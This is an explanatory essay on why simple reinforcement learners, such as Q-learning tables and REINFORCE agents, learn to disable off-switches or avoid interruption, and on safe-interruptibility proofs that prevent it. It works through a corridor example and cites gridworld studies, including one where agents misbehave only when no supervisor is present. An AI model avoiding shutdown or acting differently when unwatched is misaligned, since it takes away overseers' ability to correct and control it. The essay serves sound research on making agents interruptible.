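# Shutdown avoidance learned by reinforcement learners without a self-model

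## What do interruption, model-free learning and a self-model mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more. Interrupting it often reduces its reward, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. Researchers have seen this happen in programs so simple that they seem to have no concept of themselves or of being off. The finding bears on the old question of whether a machine needs some model of itself before it will resist shutdown.

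Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained a program to cross a grid of cells to a goal. The route passes through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops the program for the rest of the attempt. A button off the route disables this off-switch, but reaching it takes extra steps. In every training run, the program ended up heading for the button first. The program consists only of a table of numbers, one for each combination of situation and move, and a one-line rule for adjusting them. The grid comes from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, whose grids are at most ten cells by ten, so the table needs no more than 800 entries (100 cells, two settings of the button, four moves). No entry stands for the program, the supervisor or the state of being off. A second program with the same kind of table, and a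 rule that differs in a single term, left the button alone.

### Reward, return and policy

At each time step the learner, called the agent, receives a state, which describes the current situation. In Langlois and Everitt's grid, the state is an integer that encodes the agent's cell and the setting of the button. The agent takes an action (left, right, up or down), then receives a reward and a new state from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. The reward in this grid is −1 for every step and +50 for reaching the goal. An episode is one attempt, from the starting cell to the goal or to a cut-off at 100 steps, after which the grid resets. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's action in each state, and it may give probabilities instead of a fixed choice.

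What the agent learns to increase is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

which is the same as r(t) + γ G(t+1). The shorter form matters most for what follows: the return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next moment.

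At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a short detour reduces the reward's value only slightly. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that a discount factor can also be read as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. Both gridworld studies used γ = 0.99, so under this reading their agents learn as if they had a 1% chance of stopping at every step. This doesn't imply that the agents have a concept of their own end, because γ is only a multiplier applied to future rewards.

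### Learning without a model

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the split between model-free and model-based methods the first fundamental distinction in the field. A model-based method learns to predict how the environment responds to each action and uses those predictions to choose actions. A model-free method adjusts its values or action probabilities directly from experience, without learning such predictions.

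Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, illustrate the difference with an agent that finds itself, from one step to the next, in a distant part of its world. They point out that this is not unusual to a model-free learner, because it has never learned which states normally follow which.

"Model-free" describes the learning algorithm, not necessarily what the algorithm produces. A large neural network might develop something like a model without being designed to. This is much less of a concern with a table of 800 numbers, because anyone can read the whole table.

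### The two update rules

The numbers in the table are action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The estimates start out arbitrary. To act, the agent looks up the row for its current state and usually takes the action with the highest value. Sometimes (10% of the time in Langlois and Everitt's runs) it picks at random, so that it keeps trying actions that look poor.

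Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in state s′. The rule called Q-learning then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The rule called Sarsa changes the same entry like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In both, the reward plus the discounted term makes a fresh estimate of the return, built from one real reward and the table's own figure for the rest. The square bracket holds the gap between the fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of that gap the update closes. The single difference is the entry used for the next state. Q-learning takes the largest number in the row for s′, the value of the best next action as the table stands. Sarsa takes the number for a′, the action the agent actually takes next. (The name lists the ingredients: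 state, action, reward, state, action.)

For example, suppose the old entry is 30, the reward is −1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. In the next state, moving right has the value 40 and moving left has 20, and the agent, exploring at random, goes left. Q-learning still uses the value of moving right, because that is the highest available, so its new estimate is −1 + 0.99 × 40 = 38.6 and the entry rises to 30.86. Sarsa uses the value of the move the agent made, so its new estimate is −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 and the entry falls to 28.88.

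Either rule also passes value back from a reward to the moves that led to it. Murphy works through a corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end, using Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. The first episode changes only the last cell's entry for moving towards the reward, which becomes 1. The second episode sets the matching entry for the cell before it to 0.9, and the third sets the one before that to 0.81. From then on, the agent can follow the table down the corridor from the start, although it never planned a route.

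Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy. It learns the value of the best behaviour, whatever the agent does during training, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent has to walk the length of a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and it picks its move at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent still falls occasionally. Sarsa's estimates include the falls, so it learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

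The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not fully predict which learners will disable an off-switch, because Langlois and Everitt also built an on-policy variant of Sarsa that did not disable it.

Policy-gradient methods need no table of action values. They store the policy itself, as the adjustable parameters θ of a function that gives each action a probability. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, as the standard example. The agent runs its current policy for a while, adds up the return G that followed each action, and shifts the parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely:

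θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability. Later methods such as Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) add a learned value function to stabilise learning. REINFORCE and PPO are both on-policy, since the returns they use come from the agent's current behaviour.

### Interruption

An interruption is any event that stops an agent or takes over its actions, either temporarily or until the episode ends. For example, an operator may freeze a robot with a red button, or steer it away from a cliff and then hand back control. Shutdown is an interruption in which the agent stops acting altogether. Shutdown avoidance is any behaviour that lowers the chance of an interruption, whether or not the agent has a motive for it. Examples include taking a detour around a button, or a robot having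 gradually come to work only in rooms without an operator.

The same interruption can enter the learning process in two ways. Suppose the agent's policy selects "left" and the supervisor holds the agent still. If the program records the step as "action: stay", the interruption is an override, a forced change in the agent's action that lies outside the task it is learning. If the program records "action: left, result: no movement", the interruption is an environment event, and the learner treats it like any other fact about what happens when it moves left in that cell.

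In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) deliberately chose to interrupt the agent by overriding its policy, because they traced unwanted avoidance to interruptions becoming part of the task when they should stay external to it. The designers supply an interruption policy, such as "step back from the edge" or "stop moving", which temporarily replaces the agent's own. The resulting data look the same as if the agent had switched policies by itself.

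### Three things called a self-model

The word "self-model" covers at least three different things, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

The weakest candidate for a self-model is the agent's position in its own input, which every agent in these grids has. Langlois and Everitt's integer encodes the agent's cell, and the neural networks that Leike and colleagues trained receive a matrix with a number for every cell, in which one number marks where the agent is. If this is a self-model, then a lift has one, because its controller receives the floor number. If the integers were shuffled, so that state 12 became state 57 and so on, the learner would end up behaving the same way, with the rows of its table in a different order. Nothing in the table separates the part of the state that concerns the agent from the part that concerns the button. An agent can also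 hardly learn to find its way anywhere without some input that varies with its position, so if position counted as a self-model, almost no moving agent could show that shutdown avoidance can be learned without one.

A predictive self-model is an internal representation of the agent as one thing among others in the world, which the agent can use to predict what will happen to it, such as that it will fall if it steps off a ledge or stop if someone cuts the power. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning does not supply one. As Leike and colleagues observe, it treats agent and environment as strictly separate, whereas a real agent is a program running on a computer that is itself part of the environment. They test this assumption in a grid containing a flask of whisky. An agent that drinks the whisky explores at random 90% of the time from then on. An agent with a predictive self-model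 could foresee this effect on its later moves, while an agent without one would have to drink the whisky to learn about it.

A model-based learner in a grid predicts its next state, which includes its position, so in a thin sense it predicts what will happen to itself. The test for a self-model should probably be whether the model represents the agent as an object with properties of its own, such as a power supply that can fail. A bare table of transitions wouldn't pass, but it is much less obvious whether a large neural network would.

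Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, and of how people train, test, deploy and shut it down. A system can have a predictive self-model without situational awareness. For example, a robot might predict the movements of its own arm accurately but have no information about its training.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to situational awareness. In another grid from Leike and colleagues, a supervisor is present in half the episodes and punishes a short cut with a reward of −30. One element of the input shows whether the supervisor is there. Both agents they trained learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent. A single input value that correlates with a penalty is enough to produce this behaviour, even though it resembles knowing when one is being watched. Researchers' wording can also be a poor guide. Riedl and Harrison write that under their method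 an agent "will believe that it has not been interrupted", and then test the method on a table-based Q-learner. The phrase is harmless as shorthand, but it isn't evidence that the table holds beliefs.

From here on, "self-model" means a predictive self-model or situational awareness, unless the text says otherwise.

The claim to be tested is that an AI will resist shutdown only if it already has a model of itself. Resisting shutdown here means acting to keep itself running, and having a self-model means representing itself as something that people can switch off. Because the claim states a necessary condition, one sound counterexample would disprove it, but whether a case is a counterexample depends heavily on what counts as resisting.

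## How can an agent without a self-model learn to avoid being switched off?

The invented example below is a candidate counterexample small enough to work through by hand, with only four numbers in the agent's table. The agent learns to disable an off-switch because episodes in which it does so bring a higher return, and Q-learning passes that difference back to the first choice.

### The corridor example

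Each episode begins at Start, where the agent has two actions. With DIRECT, it loses 1 point and enters a corridor with a live off-switch. With BUTTON, it loses 2 points and enters a corridor where the switch no longer works. In either corridor the agent can only go forward. With the switch disabled, going forward always earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With the switch live, going forward earns 10 half the time, and the other half the supervisor switches the agent off and the episode ends with a reward of 0. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

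The interruption is an environment event. The program records only that the agent went forward and received 0. (If it recorded an override instead, the agent might learn something different.)

Going forward is worth 5 on average with the switch live and 10 with it disabled, so the true action values at Start are −1 + 5 = 4 for DIRECT and −2 + 10 = 8 for BUTTON. The agent has to learn these values, starting with all four entries at 0. The learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an entry halfway to the new estimate. Suppose the agent alternates between the two routes, and the supervisor interrupts the second of its three DIRECT episodes.

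| Episode | Route | Fresh estimate at Start | Change to the route's entry | Reward for going forward | Change to the corridor's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DIRECT | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 → −0.5 | 10 | live: 0 → 5 |
| 2 | BUTTON | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0 → −1 | 10 | disabled: 0 → 5 |
| 3 | DIRECT, interrupted | −1 + 5 = 4 | −0.5 → 1.75 | 0 | live: 5 → 2.5 |
| 4 | BUTTON | −2 + 5 = 3 | −1 → 1 | 10 | disabled: 5 → 7.5 |
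| 5 | DIRECT | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 1.75 → 1.625 | 10 | live: 2.5 → 6.25 |
| 6 | BUTTON | −2 + 7.5 = 5.5 | 1 → 3.25 | 10 | disabled: 7.5 → 8.75 |

After four episodes DIRECT still leads BUTTON by 1.75 to 1. The interruption in episode 3 lowered only the entry for the live corridor. The loss didn't reach the entry for DIRECT until episode 5, so DIRECT fell then even though nothing went wrong in that episode. After six episodes BUTTON leads by 3.25 to 1.625, and an agent that picks the highest value will press the button.

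With more practice, BUTTON climbs towards 8. DIRECT stays around 4 but never settles at a learning rate of 0.5. A long enough run of uninterrupted episodes would briefly take it past 8. It would settle if the learning rate shrank over time, as the convergence proofs that Orseau and Armstrong use assume. Sarsa would produce the same table, because each corridor offers only one action, so the best next action is always the one the agent takes.

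If the probability of interruption is p, DIRECT has an expected return of −1 + 10(1 − p), or 9 − 10p, while BUTTON returns 8 whatever p is. BUTTON therefore gives a higher expected return when 9 − 10p < 8, which means p > 0.1. More generally, avoiding interruption gives a higher expected return when the probability of interruption, multiplied by the return that an interruption destroys, exceeds the return the agent gives up to avoid it.

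The margin is much wider in the grid by Leike and colleagues. The agent has an even chance of losing the 50 points for the goal while still incurring the step penalty, so its expected loss is more than 25 points. Without discounting, a detour of 25 steps to reach the button would therefore be worthwhile.

### What is missing from the table

The words "button" and "corridor" are only there for human readers. The program uses three state numbers and two action numbers, and after six episodes the only values it has stored are 1.625, 3.25, 6.25 and 8.75. As in the larger gridworld table, no entry stands for "me", "off" or "switch". The table has no row for being off, because the episode is over by then and the update rule uses 0 for the value of anything afterward. A completed episode and an interrupted one end the same way, except for the last reward.

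Langlois and Everitt come closer to giving the interrupted state a row in the table. In their version of the grid, an interruption moves the agent into an extra cell and holds it there. They made this change so that interruptions would not depend on the agent's history. The extra cell has its own entries in the table, but any dead end, such as a cell with a broken door, would have the same ones.

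Suppose the off-switch were a toll gate that confiscates the payoff half the time, and the button were a slightly longer road around the gate. If the numbers stayed the same, the agent would end up with exactly the same table. Few people would say that this agent resists anything, or that it needs a concept of itself to take the longer road.

The table does depend on the switch in one respect, since the two corridors have separate rows. If the agent's input were the same in both, Q-learning would keep a single entry for going forward. Both routes would then lead to the same value, and the agent would choose DIRECT because it loses 1 point less. Riedl and Harrison argue that hiding the button from an agent's sensors is no protection, since the agent can discover that locking a door makes its trials longer without being aware of the button. For a simple Q-learner like this one, that is true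 only if the input changes once the door is locked. The change could be as small as one digit, and it need not show the button.

### Learning without action values

A policy-gradient learner doesn't need to store even that digit. In the corridor example, REINFORCE could store one parameter θ, which sets the probability of choosing BUTTON. Suppose the probability starts at 50% and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the usual formula for turning θ into a probability, an episode with return G then moves θ by 0.1 × G × 0.5 towards the chosen action, or away from it if G is negative.

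An episode with BUTTON returns 8 and pushes θ by 0.4 towards BUTTON. An uninterrupted episode with DIRECT returns 9 and pushes θ by 0.45 towards DIRECT, while an interrupted one returns −1 and pushes θ by 0.05 towards BUTTON. On average, choosing DIRECT pushes θ towards DIRECT by 0.2, half as far as choosing BUTTON pushes it towards BUTTON, so the probability of pressing the button tends to rise. The update uses the return that followed the choice, so it would work even if the two corridors looked identical.

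Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They trained agents with a tabular version of REINFORCE in a grid where an episode ends after four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a "shutdown-delay button", which adds four more. Under the ordinary reward scheme, agents were rewarded only for collecting coins, according to each coin's value. Their input was six numbers, giving two coordinates and whether each of three coins and the button was still there. The best coin they could reach was worth 2 without pressing the button and 3 if they pressed it. After about 131,000 episodes, the ten agents trained this way pressed the button with probability close to 1 and then collected the better coin.

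That button postpones a scheduled ending, whereas the one in the corridor disables a supervisor's switch. The learning works the same way in both cases, though, and the agent was not rewarded for the extra time itself. Thornley and colleagues describe such agents as preferring longer episodes, but by "prefer" they mean only that the agents reliably choose longer episodes over shorter ones.

Neural networks behave similarly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained networks with PPO and with A2C, another on-policy method, and tested them on 200 grids that were absent from training. With ordinary rewards, the networks settled on one episode length in each grid with probability extremely close to 1. A table could not have done this, since it has no entries for grids outside its training. The networks' input also included the number of steps left before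 shutdown. This is more information about the agent's own ending than the corridor agent gets, but a system can have such a countdown without having a self-model.

### The conditions for learning avoidance

An agent without a self-model can learn to avoid being switched off only if interruptions reduce its return and some available action changes the chance of an interruption. The agent also has to find that action while exploring, and the learning process has to continue after the interruption to make the update.

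The requirements about cost and control have a formal counterpart. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws decision problems as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. It defines an "instrumental control incentive" for cases where an agent can affect its reward through a variable. Such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In the corridor example, the path runs from the choice of route, through the interruption, to the payoff. If the button did nothing, or if the agent received the 10 points even when the supervisor switched it off, the path would be broken and the agent would have no reason to use the button. An unbroken path makes an incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on the numbers, such as whether p is above 0.1. The analysis also concerns the best policy, which a learner may not find.

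An agent without a self-model learns to avoid being switched off only if interruptions reduce its reward while it is still learning. Riedl and Harrison gave a Q-learner 10 points for every step it spent in a particular cell and −1 for every step elsewhere, in trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person walked around the grid and occasionally pressed a red button, which drove the agent away from the cell. An agent that met no interruptions in training walked straight to the cell and scored 9,967. When interruptions began only after training, the score dropped to 5,655, and the agent never disabled the button. An agent that met interruptions during training learned to disable it and scored 9,945. Disabling the button lost that agent 22 points, the equivalent of two steps away from the cell, but kept it from losing more than 4,000 to interruptions.

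An agent can learn to lower its risk of shutdown through actions that don't involve an off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of its trips out, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it back in. These interventions give the robot more reason to stay indoors. If it did, it would have learned to avoid shutdown by changing where it works, and an observer watching only the off-switch could easily miss this.

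The corridor agent must keep exploring after it has tried both actions. Suppose it always took the action with the higher value. It would try DIRECT in the first episode (if that is how it broke the initial tie) and BUTTON in the second, as before. The entry for BUTTON would then be −1, even though the agent had just earned 8 points that way, because the 10 points would have raised only the corridor's entry. The entry for DIRECT would be −0.5 and could never fall as low as −1, so the agent would take DIRECT in every later episode and never learn what the button was worth. If it made one choice in ten at random, it would return to BUTTON about once in 20 episodes, and the entry would pass 4 on the fourth visit, after some 60 more episodes.

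In a grid, the agent may need several unusual moves in a row to disable its off-switch. If one move in ten is random and there are four directions, the agent makes a particular move off its usual path once in 40 tries on average, and two in succession once in 1,600. Exploration is wider early in training, when the agent has no settled path. Thornley and colleagues, for example, made half of all moves random at the start and gradually reduced the share to one in a thousand. Even so, Riedl and Harrison report that an agent takes substantially longer to learn to disable the button if the button is further from the rewarding cell, and Leike and colleagues needed a good deal of tuning to get their agents to maximise reward at all. An agent that leaves its off-switch alone may therefore not have tried disabling it during training.

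An agent of this kind cannot learn from a shutdown that is final, because its table must survive to be updated. This condition is easy to overlook because simulations meet it automatically. When the supervisor switches off the corridor agent, the episode ends, but the program that stores the table keeps running, writes the 0 into it and starts the next episode.

### When continuing costs reward

If the payoff for going forward is −10 instead of +10 and everything else stays the same, being interrupted becomes the better outcome, because it still ends the episode with 0. DIRECT is then worth −1 − 5 = −6 and BUTTON is worth −2 − 10 = −12. After the same six episodes, the entries are −3.375 for DIRECT and −6.75 for BUTTON, so the agent leaves the switch working.

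The agent would still choose DIRECT if the two routes' penalties were swapped, so DIRECT's smaller penalty doesn't explain the choice. DIRECT would then be worth −7 and BUTTON −11, and the agent would learn to accept the larger penalty to keep the switch working. If it also had a third action that carried a penalty of 2 and always switched it off, it would learn to take that action, which would be worth −2. An agent with a drive to survive would press the button whatever the payoff was. The corridor agent prefers higher returns, and shutdown affects its choice only by replacing the return it would otherwise receive. Leike and colleagues similarly note that when shutdown is worth 0, an agent can gain by either preventing it or causing it, unless the expected future reward is exactly 0.

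That 0 is often an accident of programming. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem in imitation learning, where a network rewards an agent according to how closely its actions resemble an expert's. Common versions of the method give no reward after an episode ends. If the formula for the other rewards can only produce positive numbers, the agent earns a bonus for staying in the episode, whatever it does there. In the paper's example, an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing collects a reward of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly. With a formula that tends to produce negative numbers early in training, agents often learn to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

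*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two failures "survival bias" and "termination bias", and traces both to the implicit 0. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tasks that expose them. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. The agent should keep going in the task where every reward is +1, and leave at once in the task where every reward is −1. These tasks were designed to find bugs, not to study resistance to shutdown, which is some evidence that the effect is an ordinary feature of reward maximisation and doesn't depend on describing it in terms of off-switches.

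Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of the reversal for idealised agents. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Lowering the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour.

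Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent should do, but it can when the agent might stop early. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per minute over an eight-hour shift, and its designers subtract 2 from every reward, so it now loses 1 point per minute. The totals for full shifts all fall by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But ending a shift early now saves the robot points, when before it would have missed out on them. Martin and colleagues also observe that their agents need no explicit representation of death to respond to it effectively. Those agents do have a model of their environment, though, so the theorems are better evidence about the effect of rewards than about learning without a model.

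The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar division in 2024 from assumptions about preferences. In Thorstad's restatement of the theorem (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026), an agent that can influence its shutdown button will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. One assumption is that the agent does not care about manipulating the button as such, which excludes the extra point that the agent loses for BUTTON in the corridor. Another is that the agent predicts its choice at the next step and reasons backwards from there, but the corridor agent makes no such predictions.

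## When does interrupting a learner not teach it to resist?

The corridor agent learned to press the button because each interruption lowered its stored value for going forward. If the program records interruptions differently, the same agent with the same update rule can learn to leave the switch alone. Orseau and Armstrong worked out when this happens and proved it for several kinds of learner.

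### The corridor with an override

Suppose the agent has two actions in each corridor instead of one. FORWARD earns 10, WAIT earns 0, and both end the episode. In the corridor with the live switch, the supervisor interrupts half the episodes by making the agent WAIT. An interrupted episode still earns 0, but the program now records the action the agent carried out, so the 0 goes into the entry for WAIT, whose true value is 0. The entry for FORWARD receives only 10s, so it rises to 10.

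Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state's row, as if the agent's choices will always take effect. It therefore values DIRECT at −1 + 10 = 9 and BUTTON at −2 + 10 = 8, so the agent takes DIRECT and leaves the switch working. The supervisor still stops half of its runs, so it averages 4 points per episode, when pressing the button would have earned it 8. Langlois and Everitt cite results of this kind as evidence against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour.

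Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent carries out. That action is FORWARD half the time and WAIT the other half, so DIRECT is worth −1 + 5 = 4 on average, and the agent learns to press the button.

Q-learning arrives at the same 4 if the program records the intended action. The program then logs an interrupted step as "FORWARD, reward 0", the entry for FORWARD stays near 5, and the interruption is again an environment event. In Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning, the agent therefore submits its policy at each step and then observes the action that was taken, which it may not have chosen itself.

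### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three ingredients. An initiation function I looks at the history so far and gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt now. For example, it might give 1 when a robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a particular signal. An interruption policy supplies the actions the agent must take instead of its own. The last ingredient is a probability θ that an interruption takes hold once the initiation function has called for it. (This θ has nothing to do with the policy parameters of REINFORCE.) Together they turn the agent's own policy π, called the base policy, into an interruptible one:

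interruptible policy = θ · I · (interruption policy) + (1 − θ · I) · π

With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and its own policy the tenth time, so the red button fails one time in ten by design. θ is part of the agent and is separate from the probability that a person will press the button.

An agent may need some interruptions to fail in order to learn what going forward is worth. Suppose the supervisor stopped the corridor agent every time it entered the live corridor. The agent would never carry out FORWARD there, so the entry for it would stay at 0. DIRECT would then be worth −1, and the agent would learn to press the button even though it used Q-learning and the program recorded every action correctly. If one interruption in ten failed, the agent would occasionally go forward, and those few runs would raise the entry to 10. The original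 supervisor steps in only half the time, so the agent has plenty of chances to go forward even if every interruption succeeds.

A button that kept failing at a fixed rate would not be much use either, so Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise towards 1. The rise has to be slow. In one of their schedules, an agent visiting a state for the nth time moves at random with probability c/√n, and an interruption takes hold with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. The chance that the agent makes some particular random move without interruption is then at least proportional to

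1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every move infinitely often. If the chance of a failed interruption shrank as 1/n instead, the terms would be 1/n^1.5. Their sum is finite, so the argument would no longer work.

With c′ = 1, one interruption in ten would still fail on the hundredth visit to a state, and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. A second schedule uses the total number of steps t, with θ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) notes that schedules like these allow for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster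 rise may work in practice.

### What counts as safely interruptible

The definition of safe interruptibility assumes that interruptions stop for good late in training, after the agent has been through many of them. It compares the return the agent would get from that point under its base policy with the return of the best possible uninterrupted policy from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule with θ rising to 1 makes the difference between these returns shrink to zero (the strong version) or makes its average over time shrink to zero (the weak version).

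The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the idea less formally in its 2016 announcement of the paper, saying that the agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, whatever interruptions it has experienced. The definition allows interruptions to bias the agent for a long time, provided the bias eventually disappears.

A policy that maximizes reward under continuing interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong show this in an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in the first. In the second state, a gives 1 again, but interruptions happen there and force the agent to take b, which gives 0 in that state.

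Without interruptions, always taking a is best:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Taking b forever in the first state gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose interruptions take hold half the time. The second reward is then worth only 0.5 on average, and even if no interruption ever followed, always taking a would give

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

The true figure is lower, because there will be more interruptions. The best policy under these conditions is therefore to stay in the first state by taking b, which avoids the state where interruptions happen. If the interruptions stopped, this policy would still return 1.8 when 2 was available. The difference of 0.2 never shrinks, because θ has to rise towards 1 and b is the better choice whenever θ is at least 0.5.

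Like the warehouse robot that stays indoors, this agent avoids interruptions even though it has no button to disable. Interruptions are overrides here too, so treating them as overrides is not enough to prevent avoidance.

### Why Q-learning is safe and Sarsa is not

Q-learning updates an entry using the reward, the next state and the highest value in the next state's row. The reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action taken, whether the agent or the supervisor chose it. The highest value in the row doesn't depend on what the agent does next. So an interruption can affect which entries the program updates, and how often, but not the value each entry moves towards.

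The rest of the proof uses a standard convergence theorem. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the true values of the uninterrupted task. The schedules for θ ensure that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. As its random moves become rarer, its base policy approaches the best uninterrupted policy, which always takes the action with the highest value.

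Langlois and Everitt extended this result beyond simple interruptions to any rule that changes the agent's actions, including rules that depend on the agent's whole policy. An example is a supervisor who examines a network's internal activity and lets the agent act only if satisfied. Their proof uses the equation that Q-learning solves, which contains the task's rewards and transitions and a maximum over actions. The rule for changing actions doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without the rule. The agent still has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they note that ordinary random exploration can't guarantee this when the rule may replace the agent's actions.

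Sarsa's update includes the value of the next action taken, and the supervisor sometimes chooses that action. Its table therefore converges to the values of the interrupted behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong complete the proof by showing that Sarsa learns to take b in the two-state example.

Their remedy, Safe Sarsa, changes only the action used in the update. When the agent reaches the next state, the program draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses that action's value, whether or not the agent gets to carry it out. If the supervisor stops the agent in the live corridor, the draw will usually still be FORWARD, and the update for DIRECT uses 10 instead of 0. If one move in ten is random, the draw will be WAIT one time in twenty. These WAIT draws lower the values of both routes by half a point, to 8.5 for DIRECT and 7.5 for BUTTON, so the agent still leaves the switch alone.

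Since Safe Sarsa is itself on-policy, Langlois and Everitt trace the difference between safe and unsafe learners to the objective each algorithm pursues.

### An ideal agent that plans

Q-learning and Sarsa are simple learners, and a more capable agent might work out that interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong address this possibility with an agent that could never run on a real computer, adapted from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter. The agent starts with a list of every deterministic environment that a program could simulate, where deterministic means that the same actions always lead to the same observations. It finds the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally, it takes random actions in bursts that grow longer over time.

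Interruptions make this agent take actions it would not have chosen, but the true environment still predicts the results of those actions correctly, so the agent never has grounds to discard that environment. Because the agent can only move down the list and can't pass the true environment, it must eventually stop moving. It might stop early, at a false environment that fits all the evidence so far. But if the best policy for that environment performed noticeably worse than the best policy for the true one, some finite sequence of actions would show that the environment is false. With probability 1, the random bursts eventually include that sequence without interruption.

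The agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense when interruptions take effect with probability θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Orseau and Armstrong had to make the agent explore more to get this schedule. Their original version started a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, which would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), so 38% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. They called this "unsatisfyingly slow" and raised the probability of starting a burst to roughly 1/√t.

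They offer the result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result does show that an agent can be very good at prediction and planning without learning to resist. But this agent plans as if it will carry out the actions it chooses. Each environment on its list describes how the world responds to actions, while the override changes the agent's action before it reaches the world. The agent could therefore predict everything around it and still leave its own interruptions out of its plans. In that respect it lacks a self-model, so the theorem provides little evidence about how an agent with a self-model would behave.

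Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, makes the related objection that methods of this kind change what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so they can't help with an AI that foresees its shutdown before anyone has switched it off. He adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the code making it interruptible would have no reason to want to keep that code. Neither point contradicts the theorem, because both concern agents whose predictions include the override.

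### Several learners at once

A learner can also respond when another learner is interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the car in front and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore gain by following too closely. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them, even on a snowy road where he needs to slow down.

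Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply here because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car does. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two requirements. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and, given their current values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the possible updates must not depend on θ. This definition guarantees less in one respect, because interruptions can still influence which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

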